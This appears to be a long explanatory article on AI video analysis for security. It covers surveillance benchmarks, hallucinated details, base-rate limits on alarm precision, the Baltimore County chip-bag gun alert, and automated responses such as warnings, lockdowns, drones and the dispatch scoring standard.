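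A customer who adds three careful sentences to a prompt could therefore make the system worse without noticing. The only protection is to retest the system on the same set of labelled clips after every change. The set needs to include real or staged intrusions, because a drop in recall can't be detected from footage without any.

### Accuracy on surveillance footage

Cavasin and colleagues ran their four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 950 UCF-Crime videos of 13 kinds of crime. The models judged one frame per second of video, each frame separately, by answering a question about the crime the video was known to contain. The researchers also checked all 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by eye, and this subset gives the most useful result.

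| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

A model that answered at random would have the same figure in both columns. The gap between the columns is only 13 to 23 points for all four models, so they differ much more in how readily they answer yes than in how well they tell a crime from what happens around it. InstructBLIP has 95 percent recall, but it flags almost everything. The researchers rank Qwen2.5-VL first, using their own score, which penalises frequent alerts. A site where missed crimes matter more could reasonably choose a different model.

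The test is hard because the "other" frames come from the same videos and may show the moments just before or after the crime. On 50 videos of ordinary activity, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07 percent of frames, while InstructBLIP flagged 42 percent. But at Qwen2.5-VL's rate, 43.2 million frames a day would still produce about 30,000 false flags, which is another reason to put a detector in front of the model.

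A crime also lasts for many frames, and a single flag can be enough to alert someone. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67 percent of the crime videos, though not necessarily a frame that showed the crime. It did so in 23 percent of the shooting videos. That result is consistent with the pixel counts for handguns, and it is a reason not to rely on a small general-purpose VLM to find them.

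Larger commercial models have trouble with real footage too. *EgoPolice* (Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 185 hours of public police body-camera recordings from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, 33 students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 4.1, Llama-VID and Qwen 2.5VL. On one-minute clips, the best models were right about 77 percent of the time, and the worst were right 11 percent of the time.

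Footage from a fixed camera at a car lot should be easier to interpret than body camera footage, which is shaky and blurred. But the labels describe plain physical acts, which are simpler to judge than whether somebody means to steal a car. The researchers did not test the specialised products that police departments buy. Chung, one of the two first authors, said that even 95 percent would not be good enough to deploy for this task.

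Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Zhang and colleagues report results for models released in 2026 on a new dataset, CCTV-Anomaly. It has 1,000 test videos, 100 for each of ten kinds of incident, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite classified the incident correctly in 59.3 percent of videos, GPT-5.6-Luna in 57.6 percent, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite in 56.5 percent and the open model Qwen3-VL in 46 percent.

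Flash-Lite and Seed Lite are their makers' light models, and a top model would probably do better. Light models are still a fair test, because a site that checks thousands of clips a day has good reason to use one. The task is easier than a guard's in one respect, since every video contains an incident and the model only has to name it. At the car lot, the model must first decide whether anything has happened.

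Zhang and colleagues' own model, CamVLM, scored 75.6 percent. They built it from Qwen3-VL and trained it on 13,133 other videos from the same collection, so its 30-point gain over Qwen3-VL partly reflects training on similar footage. A security company with years of labelled clips from its customers' cameras could try the same approach. The gain may not carry over fully to a new site, though, since the gun detectors that did well on staged footage did badly on real robberies.

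### Order, time and moving the camera

Video of a person climbing into a lot contains nearly the same frames as video of a person climbing out, but in the opposite order. *SOVABench* (Rabasseda, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish such opposite actions in real surveillance footage, including loading and unloading a vehicle, opening and closing a boot, and getting in and out. Given one clip, a system has to rank other clips of the same action above clips of its opposite. Random ranking scores about 50 out of 100. The researchers found that current models still struggle with distinctions that people generally make easily.

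Sparse sampling makes this harder. NVIDIA's default of five frames from ten seconds leaves about two seconds between frames, so a climb that takes four seconds appears in two of them. The default clip also covers the end of an event, so if the climber spends a minute among the cars before the alert closes, the VLM may receive five pictures of a man in a car lot and none of the fence. The customer can change these settings, but doing so uses more tokens and lengthens the delay.

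Longer clips don't always help. When Yao and colleagues lengthened their clips from one second to three, results on ShanghaiTech mostly improved, but results on CHAD barely changed or got worse.

CamVLM chooses where to point the camera. Once a second, the model can pan, zoom or keep the view as it is. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on example camera movements, then by reinforcement learning, in which it tried different movements and received a reward based on whether its final answer was right and how much of the target stayed in view.

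The researchers simulated camera movement in these experiments by treating each full frame as the world and a crop from it, initially the middle ninth, as the camera's view. Moving the crop made up for much of what it had cut off, but both models scored higher on the whole frame. On CCTV-Anomaly, Qwen3-VL scored 36.7 percent with a fixed crop, 44 percent when it could move the crop, and 46 percent on the whole frame. CamVLM scored 70.5 percent with a moving crop and 75.6 percent on the whole frame.

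On a separate set of questions about traffic video, which it had not trained on, CamVLM scored 57 percent with a moving crop and 47.4 percent with a fixed one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 54.9 percent with the fixed crop. Camera control therefore seems to help CamVLM, but CamVLM's large lead over a general model on CCTV-Anomaly nearly disappears on unfamiliar footage.

A physical camera with a zoom lens could do better than this simulation, because zooming in on the climber would capture him in more real pixels. While zoomed in, it would not cover the rest of the fence, which a second thief could exploit, so the site's operators would also want a fixed wide camera.

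### Invented details

A VLM can describe things that are not in the picture, an error known as hallucination, because it generates each token from the text so far as well as from the image. Once a description mentions a man at a car door at night, a tool in his hand becomes a likely continuation whether or not the frames show one. If he is holding a phone that appears at only 13 pixels, the model may have little besides that likelihood to rely on.

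Prompts can make this worse. After NVIDIA's service confirms an alert, it can query the model again for a fuller description. The sample prompt for a vehicle collision calls for estimated speeds, trajectories and visible damage. Five frames may not contain that information, and a model told to report it will often give an answer anyway. NVIDIA leaves the second query off by default. A site that turns it on could reduce the risk by telling the model to write "not visible" where that applies and testing whether it does.

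It is hard to say how often descriptions of surveillance video contain invented details, because the usual tests don't count them. Cavasin and colleagues used frequent yes answers as a proxy for hallucination, but acknowledge that these don't directly prove error. Zhang and colleagues scored captions out of 100, with 20 points each for the right location, time of day, subjects, activities and objects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 63 points and CamVLM 76.3. As described, this scoring would still give full marks to a caption that got all five right but mentioned a knife that wasn't in the video.

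For a security agent, the added knife could be the most harmful mistake. An operator who reads "man with knife" before opening the clip may think they see a knife too, and a dispatcher who only hears the description has no footage to check it against. Omissions are also dangerous. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which CamVLM describes running as walking and overlooks a fall. Hakimo's operators once called the emergency services for this sort of event.

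### Whether the written reason explains the verdict

The record for the fence climber contains a sentence of reasoning that may have partly caused the verdict. In NVIDIA's format the reasoning comes first, so its tokens are among the inputs when the model produces the letter for its verdict. If a prompt asked for the letter first, the model would be writing a justification for an answer it had already given.

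Even when a model gives its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning can leave out other causes of the answer. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, a longer version of the same question made the model miss most of the anomalies it caught with the medium-length version. Those prompts allowed no explanation. If the model had explained a missed theft, it would presumably have written that the people were behaving normally, and readers would not have learned that the length of the prompt caused the error.

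A site can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdict by altering the details they mention. If the stated reason for confirming an intrusion is that a person climbed the fence, an engineer can blank out the fence and run the clip again. If the verdict stays the same, that suggests the fence was not decisive. The engineer can also swap the meanings of answer options A and B. If the model keeps choosing A, its reasoning had little to do with the clip. Either check needs a few hundred clips, since a single changed verdict could be due to chance.

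NVIDIA documents how to store the reasoning but reports no test of this kind. Cavasin et al. and Yao et al. asked only for a yes, a no or a digit, so their results can't settle the question either. Until someone runs such tests on surveillance footage, the sentence in the log is most useful as a claim about the clip, because an operator can check in a few seconds whether a person drops into the lot.

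## Why most alarms about rare threats are false

An operator may need only a few seconds to check one clip, but the workload depends on how many clips arrive. The operator's alertness probably depends on how many of those clips show a real intruder. At a site where intrusions are rare, hardly any clips will show one, even when the detector and the VLM are both very good.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

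Suppose a system judges N events, and a share b of them are real threats (the base rate). There are then N × b threats and N × (1 − b) harmless events. If r is the system's recall, it raises r × N × b true alarms. If f is its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, it also raises f × N × (1 − b) false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

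precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause (here, a threat) given an observed effect (here, an alarm). The false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus the precision. When threats are rare, a system with a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent can be wrong in 99 percent of its alarms.

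The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied the rule to detecting break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). In the journal version, Axelsson (2000) explains the problem with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1 percent, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 99 in 10,098 chance of being sick, or about 1 percent. Overlooking the rarity of the disease is called the base-rate fallacy.

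*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, and that the required rate may sometimes be too low to achieve. The formula shows that when the base rate b is tiny, precision reaches 50 percent only if the false-alarm rate f is no larger than r × b. Since recall r can't exceed 1, f has to be at least as low as b. If one event in 100,000 is a threat, the system can reach that precision only if it raises a false alarm on at most one harmless event in 100,000. The derivation doesn't depend on what the events are, so it applies to camera images as well as computer logs.

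### One intruder among 30,000 triggers

This example returns to the company with 500 cameras and uses illustrative figures. A trigger is any detection that goes on to the VLM. Each camera's detector produces two false triggers a day, so the company gets 1,000 a day, or 30,000 in a 30-day month. It has one real intrusion a month across all its sites. The detector's recall is 95 percent, so it produces 0.95 true triggers a month on average, and about one trigger in 31,600 is real.

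The VLM then removes 99 percent of the false triggers and keeps 95 percent of the real ones. Each month, the operators see 300 false alarms, or ten a night, and about 0.9 true ones, a precision of 0.3 percent.

The table shows how precision changes with the share of false triggers the VLM removes, assuming it keeps 95 percent of the real ones.

| False triggers removed | False alarms left per month | Precision |
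|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| 99% | 300 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 2.9% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 23% |
| 99.997% | 0.9 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the VLM can wrongly confirm only about one in 33,000 false triggers. Even to match the 10 percent precision of Austin's burglar alarms, which police departments consider a nuisance, it would have to reject about 99.97 percent of false triggers.

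Better recall would hardly improve precision. If both models caught every intruder, precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.33 percent, whereas halving the false alarms would double it. These figures illustrate Axelsson's point. Recall still matters because the company bought the system to catch intruders, but improving it wouldn't reduce the ten false alarms a night.

The example's 95 percent recall is also generous. The open models that Song and Lee tested reached a recall of only 16 percent at the same 1 percent false positive rate. At that recall, the company's system would catch fewer than one intruder in six, and its precision would fall to 0.05 percent. A model trained for the task should do better, but it would need a much higher recall to match the example.

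Whether a precision of 0.3 percent is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If an operator takes a minute to review each clip, the company catches 90 percent of its intruders for ten minutes of work a night, which is worthwhile. If the software called the police by itself, the same alarms would cause 300 needless visits a month. A visit usually takes two officers 20 minutes, so the police would spend 200 officer-hours a month for an average of less than one intruder.

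A company can also improve precision without a better model by focusing on events with a higher base rate of intrusions. Suppose half of all intrusions but a tenth of false triggers occur between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. Alarms from those hours would then have a precision of about 1.5 percent, five times the overall figure. The company could send these alarms to an operator immediately and require stronger evidence for the rest of the day, though it would then miss more daytime intruders.

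Another approach is to find out what causes the false alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), which returns to Axelsson's argument two decades later, recommends analysing false positives as deeply as true ones. The advice suits cameras because a flapping tarpaulin or a spider on the lens can set off the same camera hundreds of times. If five of the 500 cameras produced half the false triggers, fixing the causes at those five, perhaps an afternoon's work, would achieve as much as halving the VLM's error rate, though the company would still be far from 99.997 percent.

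### When both models judge the same poor picture

The calculation multiplied the error rates of two stages, which is valid only if the VLM's rates hold for the clips that the detector sends it. A supplier is more likely to have measured the VLM on a general collection of clips. Multiplying that figure by the detector's can give a badly wrong result, because a dark or blurred image tends to mislead both models.

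Here is an invented case with 100,000 harmless events, 2,000 of which the camera captured badly.

| | Clear image | Poor image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless events | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Detector triggers | 980 (1%) | 600 (30%) | 1,580 |
| VLM would confirm, if it judged every event | 196 (0.2%) | 800 (40%) | 996 |
| Both models wrong | 2 | 240 | 242 |

The VLM rejects 85 percent of the detector's 1,580 false triggers and confirms the other 242 as alarms. Tested alone on all the events, it has a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, which would produce only about 16 false alarms here if its errors were independent of the detector's. They are not independent, because the detector has in effect selected the images that the VLM is most likely to get wrong.

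The detector mostly finds clearly visible intruders, and the VLM should recognise a larger share of those than of intruders in general. Multiplying the two stages' rates may therefore understate how many intruders the whole system catches, as well as how many false alarms it raises. The only way to know is to run both stages together on the same footage and count the intruders caught and the false alarms.

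The same caution applies to adding a human reviewer who looks at the same picture. In October 2025, Omnilert's software flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The company told CBS News (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*) that the image "closely resembled a gun" and that its staff had verified it before passing it on. But the school district's own safety staff looked at the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, so reviewers don't always repeat the software's errors.

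A second sensor of a different kind is a better check than a second model examining the same image. Darkness doesn't affect a vibration sensor on the fence, and a lorry that sets off that sensor doesn't look like a man on camera. A gale could set off both, but that should happen less often than two models misreading the same blurred frame.

### What Baltimore County's figures measure

After the Kenwood alert, Maryland's inspector general for education investigated Baltimore County Public Schools' use of Omnilert and produced one of the few independent counts of how a camera system's alerts turn out. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's report put the number of cameras at 9,500 and found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 percent of which required alerting the police. The district's *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives over 7,000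 cameras, so any rate per camera is uncertain by about a third.

That 1 percent is a share of only the alerts that reached the district. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's finding that, before anything reached the district, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 percent of the objects its software had flagged. If the two figures cover the same period, about 4,000 of every 100,000 flagged objects became alerts to the district, and fewer than 40 of those called for the police.

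In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, claims that the county has 12 false positives a day. He is arguing a case, but the number is plausible, since it would come to about 8,800 in two years. Across 9,500 cameras, that is one alert per camera every 26 months. If the 12 are what remained after 96 percent were filtered out, the software flagged about 300 objects a day, or about one per camera per month. The car lot company's invented detectors trigger about 60 times as often. A gun detector can therefore trigger very rarely on each camera, and still almost none of its alerts will need the police.

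The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes the inspector general's finding as showing that 99 percent of alerts were false positives, and the students make a similar claim in their lawsuit. Matthews objects that some of the alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. This is a fair objection when judging how well the software recognizes objects, but it changes little for the staff who have to respond, because at least 99 in 100 alerts still turned out not to need the police.

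The figure records what staff decided, not what was in the camera's view. In Baltimore County, staff either validate an alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. If they cancelled an alert for a real gun by mistake, it would count among the alerts that needed no police. An alert for a gun on an officer's belt might count there too, although the software had recognised the gun correctly. Like Austin's log of alarm calls, the figure contains no information about recall.

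The 1 percent is the software's precision. Calculating its false-alarm rate, as the formula defines it, would require the number of harmless objects that passed in front of the cameras. That number must be enormous, and the share of those objects that raised an alert must be tiny. The formula predicts low precision even for good software in a place where visible guns are very rare. The same software would have higher precision in a district with more guns, so a buyer can't use the 1 percent to compare Omnilert with a competitor that works elsewhere.

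The figure is not directly comparable with the 10 percent of Austin's burglar alarm calls that were not false, because Austin counted calls that reached the police, while Baltimore County counted alerts that reached school staff, who cancelled nearly all of them. A proper comparison would need the number of times officers went to a Baltimore County school because of an alert and found a gun.

Omnilert accepts many false alarms on purpose. The company told WMAR-2 News that it had built the system to send people "anything that could be a firearm", because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That amounts to setting a low threshold, which is defensible if the people who receive the alerts have time to check them.

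The base rate also affects what a score means. According to the students' lawsuit, the software gave a 90 percent probability that the object at Kenwood was a gun. Suppose, as a guess, that half the images the software learned from contained guns and that its scores were accurate for that mixture. A score of 90 percent then means that guns produce images like this one nine times as often as other objects do. If one in 10,000 objects that people hold in front of a school's cameras is a gun, the chance that this one is a gun is about nine in 10,000, or 0.09 percent. A principal who reads "90 percent" on a phone will naturally take it for the chance that a student is armed.

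The neighbouring city of Baltimore has a more extreme count, from Evolv's walk-through scanners rather than cameras. School officials said in CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* that the scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and raise an alert for roughly 30 percent of them, nearly always because of laptops, cans and drink containers. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 750,000 in a school year of 180 days. In the last full school year the scanners found no weapons, so their precision was zero. The schools can tolerate this because each alert leads to a bag search at the door, about 155 per school each morning, and not to a call for armed police.

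A weapon detection system could judge 99.9 percent of events correctly and still be wrong in almost all its alarms if real weapons are rare enough. The Maryland Center for School Safety is right that a person must verify every alert, but its reason, that no system is 100 percent accurate, understates the problem.

### A 90 percent reduction

If the "90% reduction in false and irrelevant alerts" that Hakimo advertises is real and applies to the company with 500 cameras, the company's false triggers would fall from 30,000 a month to 3,000, or 100 a night. At a minute per clip, reviewing them would take 50 hours a month instead of 500. But even if the product still flagged every real intruder, precision would be only about 0.03 percent, so almost all of the remaining alarms would be false.

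The phrase "false and irrelevant" covers two kinds of alert. An alert triggered by a shadow is false, while an alert about an employee working late is correct but irrelevant. A site could remove irrelevant alerts by changing a schedule or switching off one type of alert, without improving what the software recognises. If irrelevant alerts were most of the original total, the product could meet the 90 percent claim and still mistake nearly as many shadows for people as before.

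Hakimo's product page doesn't give the baseline for its 90 percent reduction. A customer whose old cameras reported every movement might start from 20 alerts per camera a day and would still have two after a 90 percent cut. Another who already had a good person detector might start from two and would need a much better product to reach 0.2. A company that averages over its customers will therefore get a larger average reduction if many of them had poor equipment before.

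The page also gives no figure for missed threats, and without one the reduction means little. Software that closed every alarm would achieve a 100 percent reduction. In the running example, it would also classify 99.997 percent of the triggers correctly, because that share of them is false. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a product can detect rare threats. An operator can also get a 90 percent reduction from an ordinary threshold by raising it far enough and accepting the misses.

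Some of Omnilert's claims are too vague to test. According to The New Republic, the company has said that its software tells guns apart from phones and hand tools to "diminish false positives". Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a lawsuit over the Antioch shooting quotes Omnilert's promise of "unparalleled reliability". Hakimo does offer a number, but to make such a number useful, a supplier would have to state the false alarms per camera per day before and after installation, with the same cameras and alert types. It would also have to state the share of known or staged intrusions that the system caught in each period.

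### Misses among the closed alarms

In the running example, the two models together miss about 1.2 intrusions a year. The detector fails to trigger on about half of these, and the VLM closes the other half as false alarms. If the software closes alarms without human review, the log records each of those intrusions as a resolved nuisance alarm. A monthly report showing a 99 percent cut in false alarms would therefore show a slightly larger cut if the VLM closed every intrusion.

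Some misses come to light by other means, as the one at Antioch High School did when the student fired. But a miss may leave no trace if an intruder looks around and leaves, or a student takes out a pistol and puts it back. Baltimore City's scanners found no weapons in a school year, which could mean that they deterred people from bringing weapons, as an official quoted by CBS News said, or that they missed them. The Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, has alleged that Evolv's scanners failed to detect weapons in schools on several occasions.

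A site can estimate the misses by having people review a random sample of the alarms that the software closed. This works well for common events. Suppose an office building uses the software to catch people who slip through a door behind a colleague. In a month the software closes 29,000 alarms and escalates 1,000, of which 600 are real. Reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the closed alarms and find ten real cases, or 1 percent. This suggests that about 290 of the 29,000 closed alarms were real, so the software recognised 600 of about 890 real cases, a recall of 67 percent for this stage. Because the sample contained only ten real cases, the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 53 to 81 percent.

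The reviewers should watch each clip before they read the VLM's verdict or description, which could influence what they see.

Checking a random sample of closed alarms is nearly useless for finding rare threats. The company with 500 cameras closes 29,700 alarms a month, and on average one closed alarm in 625,000 is a real intrusion. Reviewers who checked 1,000 a month would expect to find one real intrusion every 52 years. If they checked 3,000 and found none, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was real, but that would still allow for about 30 missed intrusions a month.

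If the VLM provides probabilities, the reviewers can do better by checking many of the closed alarms that came close to the threshold and only a few of the rest, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sample. They can also count how often the VLM misses anyone inside the fence after closing time, including salesmen who come back for their keys and teenagers taking a short cut. Such people appear more often than thieves, and a VLM that closes their clips as "no person" would probably do the same with a thief's. When the company learns of a theft, it can search the closed alarms from that night to find out which stage failed.

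None of this helps find intrusions the detector missed, because they produce no alarm to close. To find those, someone has to watch stretches of raw footage or climb the fence on purpose to see whether the system raises an alarm.

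## Warnings, locks, drones and calls to the police

After an agent flags someone as climbing into the car lot, it can do anything from logging the event to calling the police. The table ranks the usual responses by how much harm each can do when it isn't needed. The times are rough estimates.

| Response | Typical trigger | Time to take effect | Can the site undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Any event | Immediate | Yes, if someone notices the error |
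| Message to staff | An event that the response procedure lists | Seconds, plus the time until someone reads it | Yes, with a second message |
| Lights or speaker warning | A person in a closed area | About 10 seconds | No, but the harm is usually small |
| Locking or unlocking doors | A weapon or a forced door | About a second | The lock, yes; its effects, not always |
| Guard | An ignored warning | Minutes | Until the guard arrives |
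| Drone or robot | A weapon, a panic button or a remote alarm | Seconds to minutes | Until it touches or hurts someone |
| Call to the police | A likely crime or a danger to life | Minutes, often far longer for a burglar alarm | Sometimes, until officers arrive |

The ranking is reversed when the threat is real. If the climber is a thief and the agent only logs him, the mildest response, the company can lose several cars.

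A wrong log entry does no immediate harm, though it can mislead an investigator later. Messages to staff mainly take up their attention. Ambient.ai claims in *Agentic Physical Security* that large enterprises get more than a million alarms a year from doors forced or held open. That is about 2,700 a day, and staff would not read a message about each one. Even after the 95 percent cut the company advertises, about 137 a day would remain.

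### How a speaker warning is made

A template or a language model can turn the VLM's description of the scene into a warning, which a speech synthesiser converts to audio and the software plays through a loudspeaker near the camera. *Deploying Agentic AI in Physical Security* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from LVT, a company that sells such systems. The warning begins "You with the red cap standing next to the fence", then tells the man that he is trespassing and must leave.

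A recorded message can play to an empty lot, so a thief has little reason to take it seriously. A warning that mentions his cap suggests that someone is watching. According to Wang, the software also varies the pitch and tone of the voice to sound more human. If the man stays, the software can raise the volume, use sterner words, flash the lights or follow him with a spotlight. The example warning has 24 words and takes about ten seconds to speak, much longer than the half second or so that a VLM may need to check a clip.

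Detail in a spoken warning can also backfire. If the warning gets the color of the man's cap wrong, he learns that the system's vision is unreliable. If there are two men by the fence, each may think the warning is for the other. And if he is the salesman who left his keys in the office, the site has accused an employee of trespassing. A message such as "This lot is closed, please leave or call the number on the gate" would work equally well for the thief, the salesman and the teenager. A site that wants more detail could mention only clothing and position, because a model's estimate of someone's race or age adds little and may insult them.

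Wang gives no figure for how often people leave after a warning, and in Hakimo's story about the dealership, the person ignored the automatic warning. A vendor's success rate would mean little without a comparison, because some people would have left anyway. A salesman fetching his keys will leave once he has them, and a company that counts every departure after a warning as a success would wrongly count his. A fair test would play warnings on randomly chosen nights, keep the loudspeaker silent on the others, and compare how long intruders stay and what they take.

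### Locking doors and sending guards

Lumana's *AI Agent*, a product page from another video security company, shows an armed man outside a building with two notices, "Gun detected" and "Lockdown initiated". The software can send the lockdown command to the door system over a network or through a simple electrical contact. An electric lock moves in about a second and an operator can release it just as quickly, but a student in the corridor when the classrooms lock may have nowhere to go until then. Fire rules generally require that people can still get out, so a lockdown mostly prevents entry and doesn't separate an attacker from people already in the room with him.

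A false lockdown frightens people and stops work, as happened at the Florida school with the clarinet. Unlocking a door by mistake can be worse, because a thief may get in before it is locked again. A cautious site might let the agent lock outside doors by itself but require a person to unlock them, except in a fire.

A guard on the site may take a few minutes to reach the fence, and one who covers several sites may take half an hour. Either way, the guard leaves another post empty. Until the guard arrives, the monitoring centre can call them back by radio. The guard can then correct the agent's mistake by asking the salesman who he is. But the agent's description affects how that conversation starts, since a guard who expects a man with a knife will approach differently from one who expects a man at the fence.

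### Drones and robots that only look

A drone with a camera can check a doubtful alarm before anyone goes to the site. The best-known examples belong to police forces rather than to the sites themselves. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that drones in St. Louis can arrive within 70 seconds of dispatch, and that those in Chula Vista, California, take about 97 seconds and have flown more than 25,000 missions. New York's police drones fly themselves to selected calls, including robberies, and stream video to officers' phones.

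Such a drone can invade people's privacy or crash, but a needless flight usually does less harm than a needless visit by armed officers. A drone can also do less than officers can. Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer, told Fernández that a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene, or put hands on a patient".

Like a drone, a security robot on wheels can carry a camera and a loudspeaker to where an alarm went off. It can stay there longer than a drone, whose battery soon runs down, but a kerb or a locked gate may stop it, and a heavy robot can injure someone it runs into. If either machine is only there to look, the site can call it back without much harm done, but this is no longer true once the machine can use force.

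### RADAR at Godby High School

ZeroEyes (2026) announced on 12 May that Amos P. Godby High School in Tallahassee, Florida, is the first school to install RADAR (Real-time Alert, Detection And Response). In this system, ZeroEyes' software looks for guns on the school's cameras, a 3D map from Ark Strategic shows where the camera is, and drones from Campus Guardian Angel confront the attacker. WTXL's *Leon County Schools rolling out new drone security system at Godby High* reports that a team with four pilots operates about 30 drones.

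The autonomous part of RADAR seems to end with the detection, because people launch and fly the drones. The drones deploy "in tandem" with the alert that ZeroEyes' staff send after checking a detection, or when someone presses a panic button. It is unclear from the phrase "in tandem" whether a confirmed detection goes directly to the drone team. According to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, trained pilots in Austin, Texas, start the nearest drones after an alert and look for the attacker through the school's cameras and the drones' own. In Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, Justin Marston, the head of Campus Guardian Angel, describes colleagues who track the gunman, choose camera views and talk to police and teachers. A tactical commander works with them.

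The drones can use considerable force. The Washington Times (2025) described a drone that orders a person to drop the gun, then uses sirens, pepper balls and flash-bangs, and finally rams them. In October 2026, Police1 listed sirens, strobe lights, pepper gel and ramming at up to 60 mph. Marston said the company has no plans to arm the drones with lethal weapons, but a drone that hits the wrong person at 60 mph could injure them badly.

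Reports conflict on who authorises the use of force. In November 2025 The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could do so. By October 2026, according to Police1, Marston was saying that the company would ask the police for permission but would not wait for it in an emergency. The rule may have changed, or the earlier report may have left out the exception. Every school shooting is an emergency, so the later version in effect leaves the decision to company staff in another state. Broward County, one of the three Florida districts in the pilot, said that it had not authorised any specific drone capability, including pepper spray.

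### Whether the drones would arrive in time

The company aims to launch within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. ZeroEyes says it can send an alert as little as three to five seconds after detecting a gun. If both companies met these targets, a drone would reach the gunman 18 to 20 seconds after a camera detected the gun. All the shots at Antioch High School came within 17 seconds. A drone might still have arrived in time if a camera had detected the gun well before the first shot, and it would have a better chance in a longer attack. Marston told WTXL that most school shootings last less than two minutes, while police typically take five or six minutes to arrive in numbers.

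Doors are a more basic problem. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the drones can't fly through closed doors, though they can break windows without ballistic film. The panic buttons that call the drones can also start a lockdown, in which teachers close and lock their doors. This protects the students inside but also stops a drone from reaching a gunman who is already in a classroom. Marston told DroneLife (2025) that if the gunman shuts himself in, the plan is to guard the area.

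Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that gunmen move fast and that several teachers often press their buttons at once, which makes it hard to tell where the attacker is. The best argument for connecting the drones to gun detection is that a camera alert includes a location. The connection helps only where the cameras run the software and the drones are close. At Deltona High School, another school in the pilot, the company placed its 13 boxes, each holding three drones, in a few strategic locations and did not try to protect the whole school, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus*.

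Dorn's main objection is that schools should first take measures far more likely to prevent deaths, such as practising lockdowns. State grants pay for the pilot schools, but other schools would have to weigh the cost of the drones against such measures. Leasing the drones and the response team costs about 50 cents per square foot a year, or about $100,000 for a school of 200,000 square feet.

### Results of the Florida pilot

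In June, officials at Godby staged a threat. WTXL's *Leon County schools implements real-time threat detection system ahead fall 2026 semester* reports that the system followed the suspect's movements and helped guide police to him, but gives no times or error counts. The district expected the drones to be operational before the autumn term. Deltona began using its system that autumn, but Police1 reported in October that, according to officials, at least five participating schools in Florida and Georgia did not yet have operational systems.

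The news coverage from May to October describes demonstrations and training but reports no measured results. Marston acknowledges that nobody has used the drones in a real school shooting. Drills could still show how long the drones take to arrive when doors are closed and the pilots don't know where the attacker is. It would also help to know how often false alerts launch the drones, because a drone racing through a crowded corridor is dangerous.

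### How an alarm reaches the police

Monitoring centres in the United States contact the police dispatch centre by phone or over a data link. Some police departments refuse to respond to unverified burglar alarms, and others give them low priority.

The Monitoring Association, the industry's trade body, has written a standard called TMA-AVS-01 to tell dispatchers more about each alarm. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* defines five levels, which would apply to the car lot roughly like this:

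| Level | Meaning | At the car lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the police | The salesman confirms by phone that he is the man on camera |
| 1 | A call with little or no further information | A fence sensor trips, but no camera covers the spot |
| 2 | A person is present, or very probably present, with unknown intent | An unidentified man is inside the fence |
| 3 | A threat to property | He smashes a car window |
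| 4 | A threat to life | He points a gun at the guard |

A call's level doesn't oblige the police to respond. A department that requires evidence of a crime could reasonably decline a Level 2 call, because a man inside the fence may be a salesman who has committed no crime.

A marked-up draft of The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024) gives the detailed rules. The association revised the standard again in December 2024, so the current wording may differ. Under the draft, every intrusion alarm starts at Level 1, and new information can raise or lower its level. At Levels 1 and 2, the monitoring centre tries to reach the customer before it calls the police. At Level 3 it can skip that step if local rules and the site's instructions allow, and at Level 4 it calls the police immediately. If software wrongly rated an alarm Level 4, the police would therefore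 be called with the fewest checks.

### Whether software can assign the level

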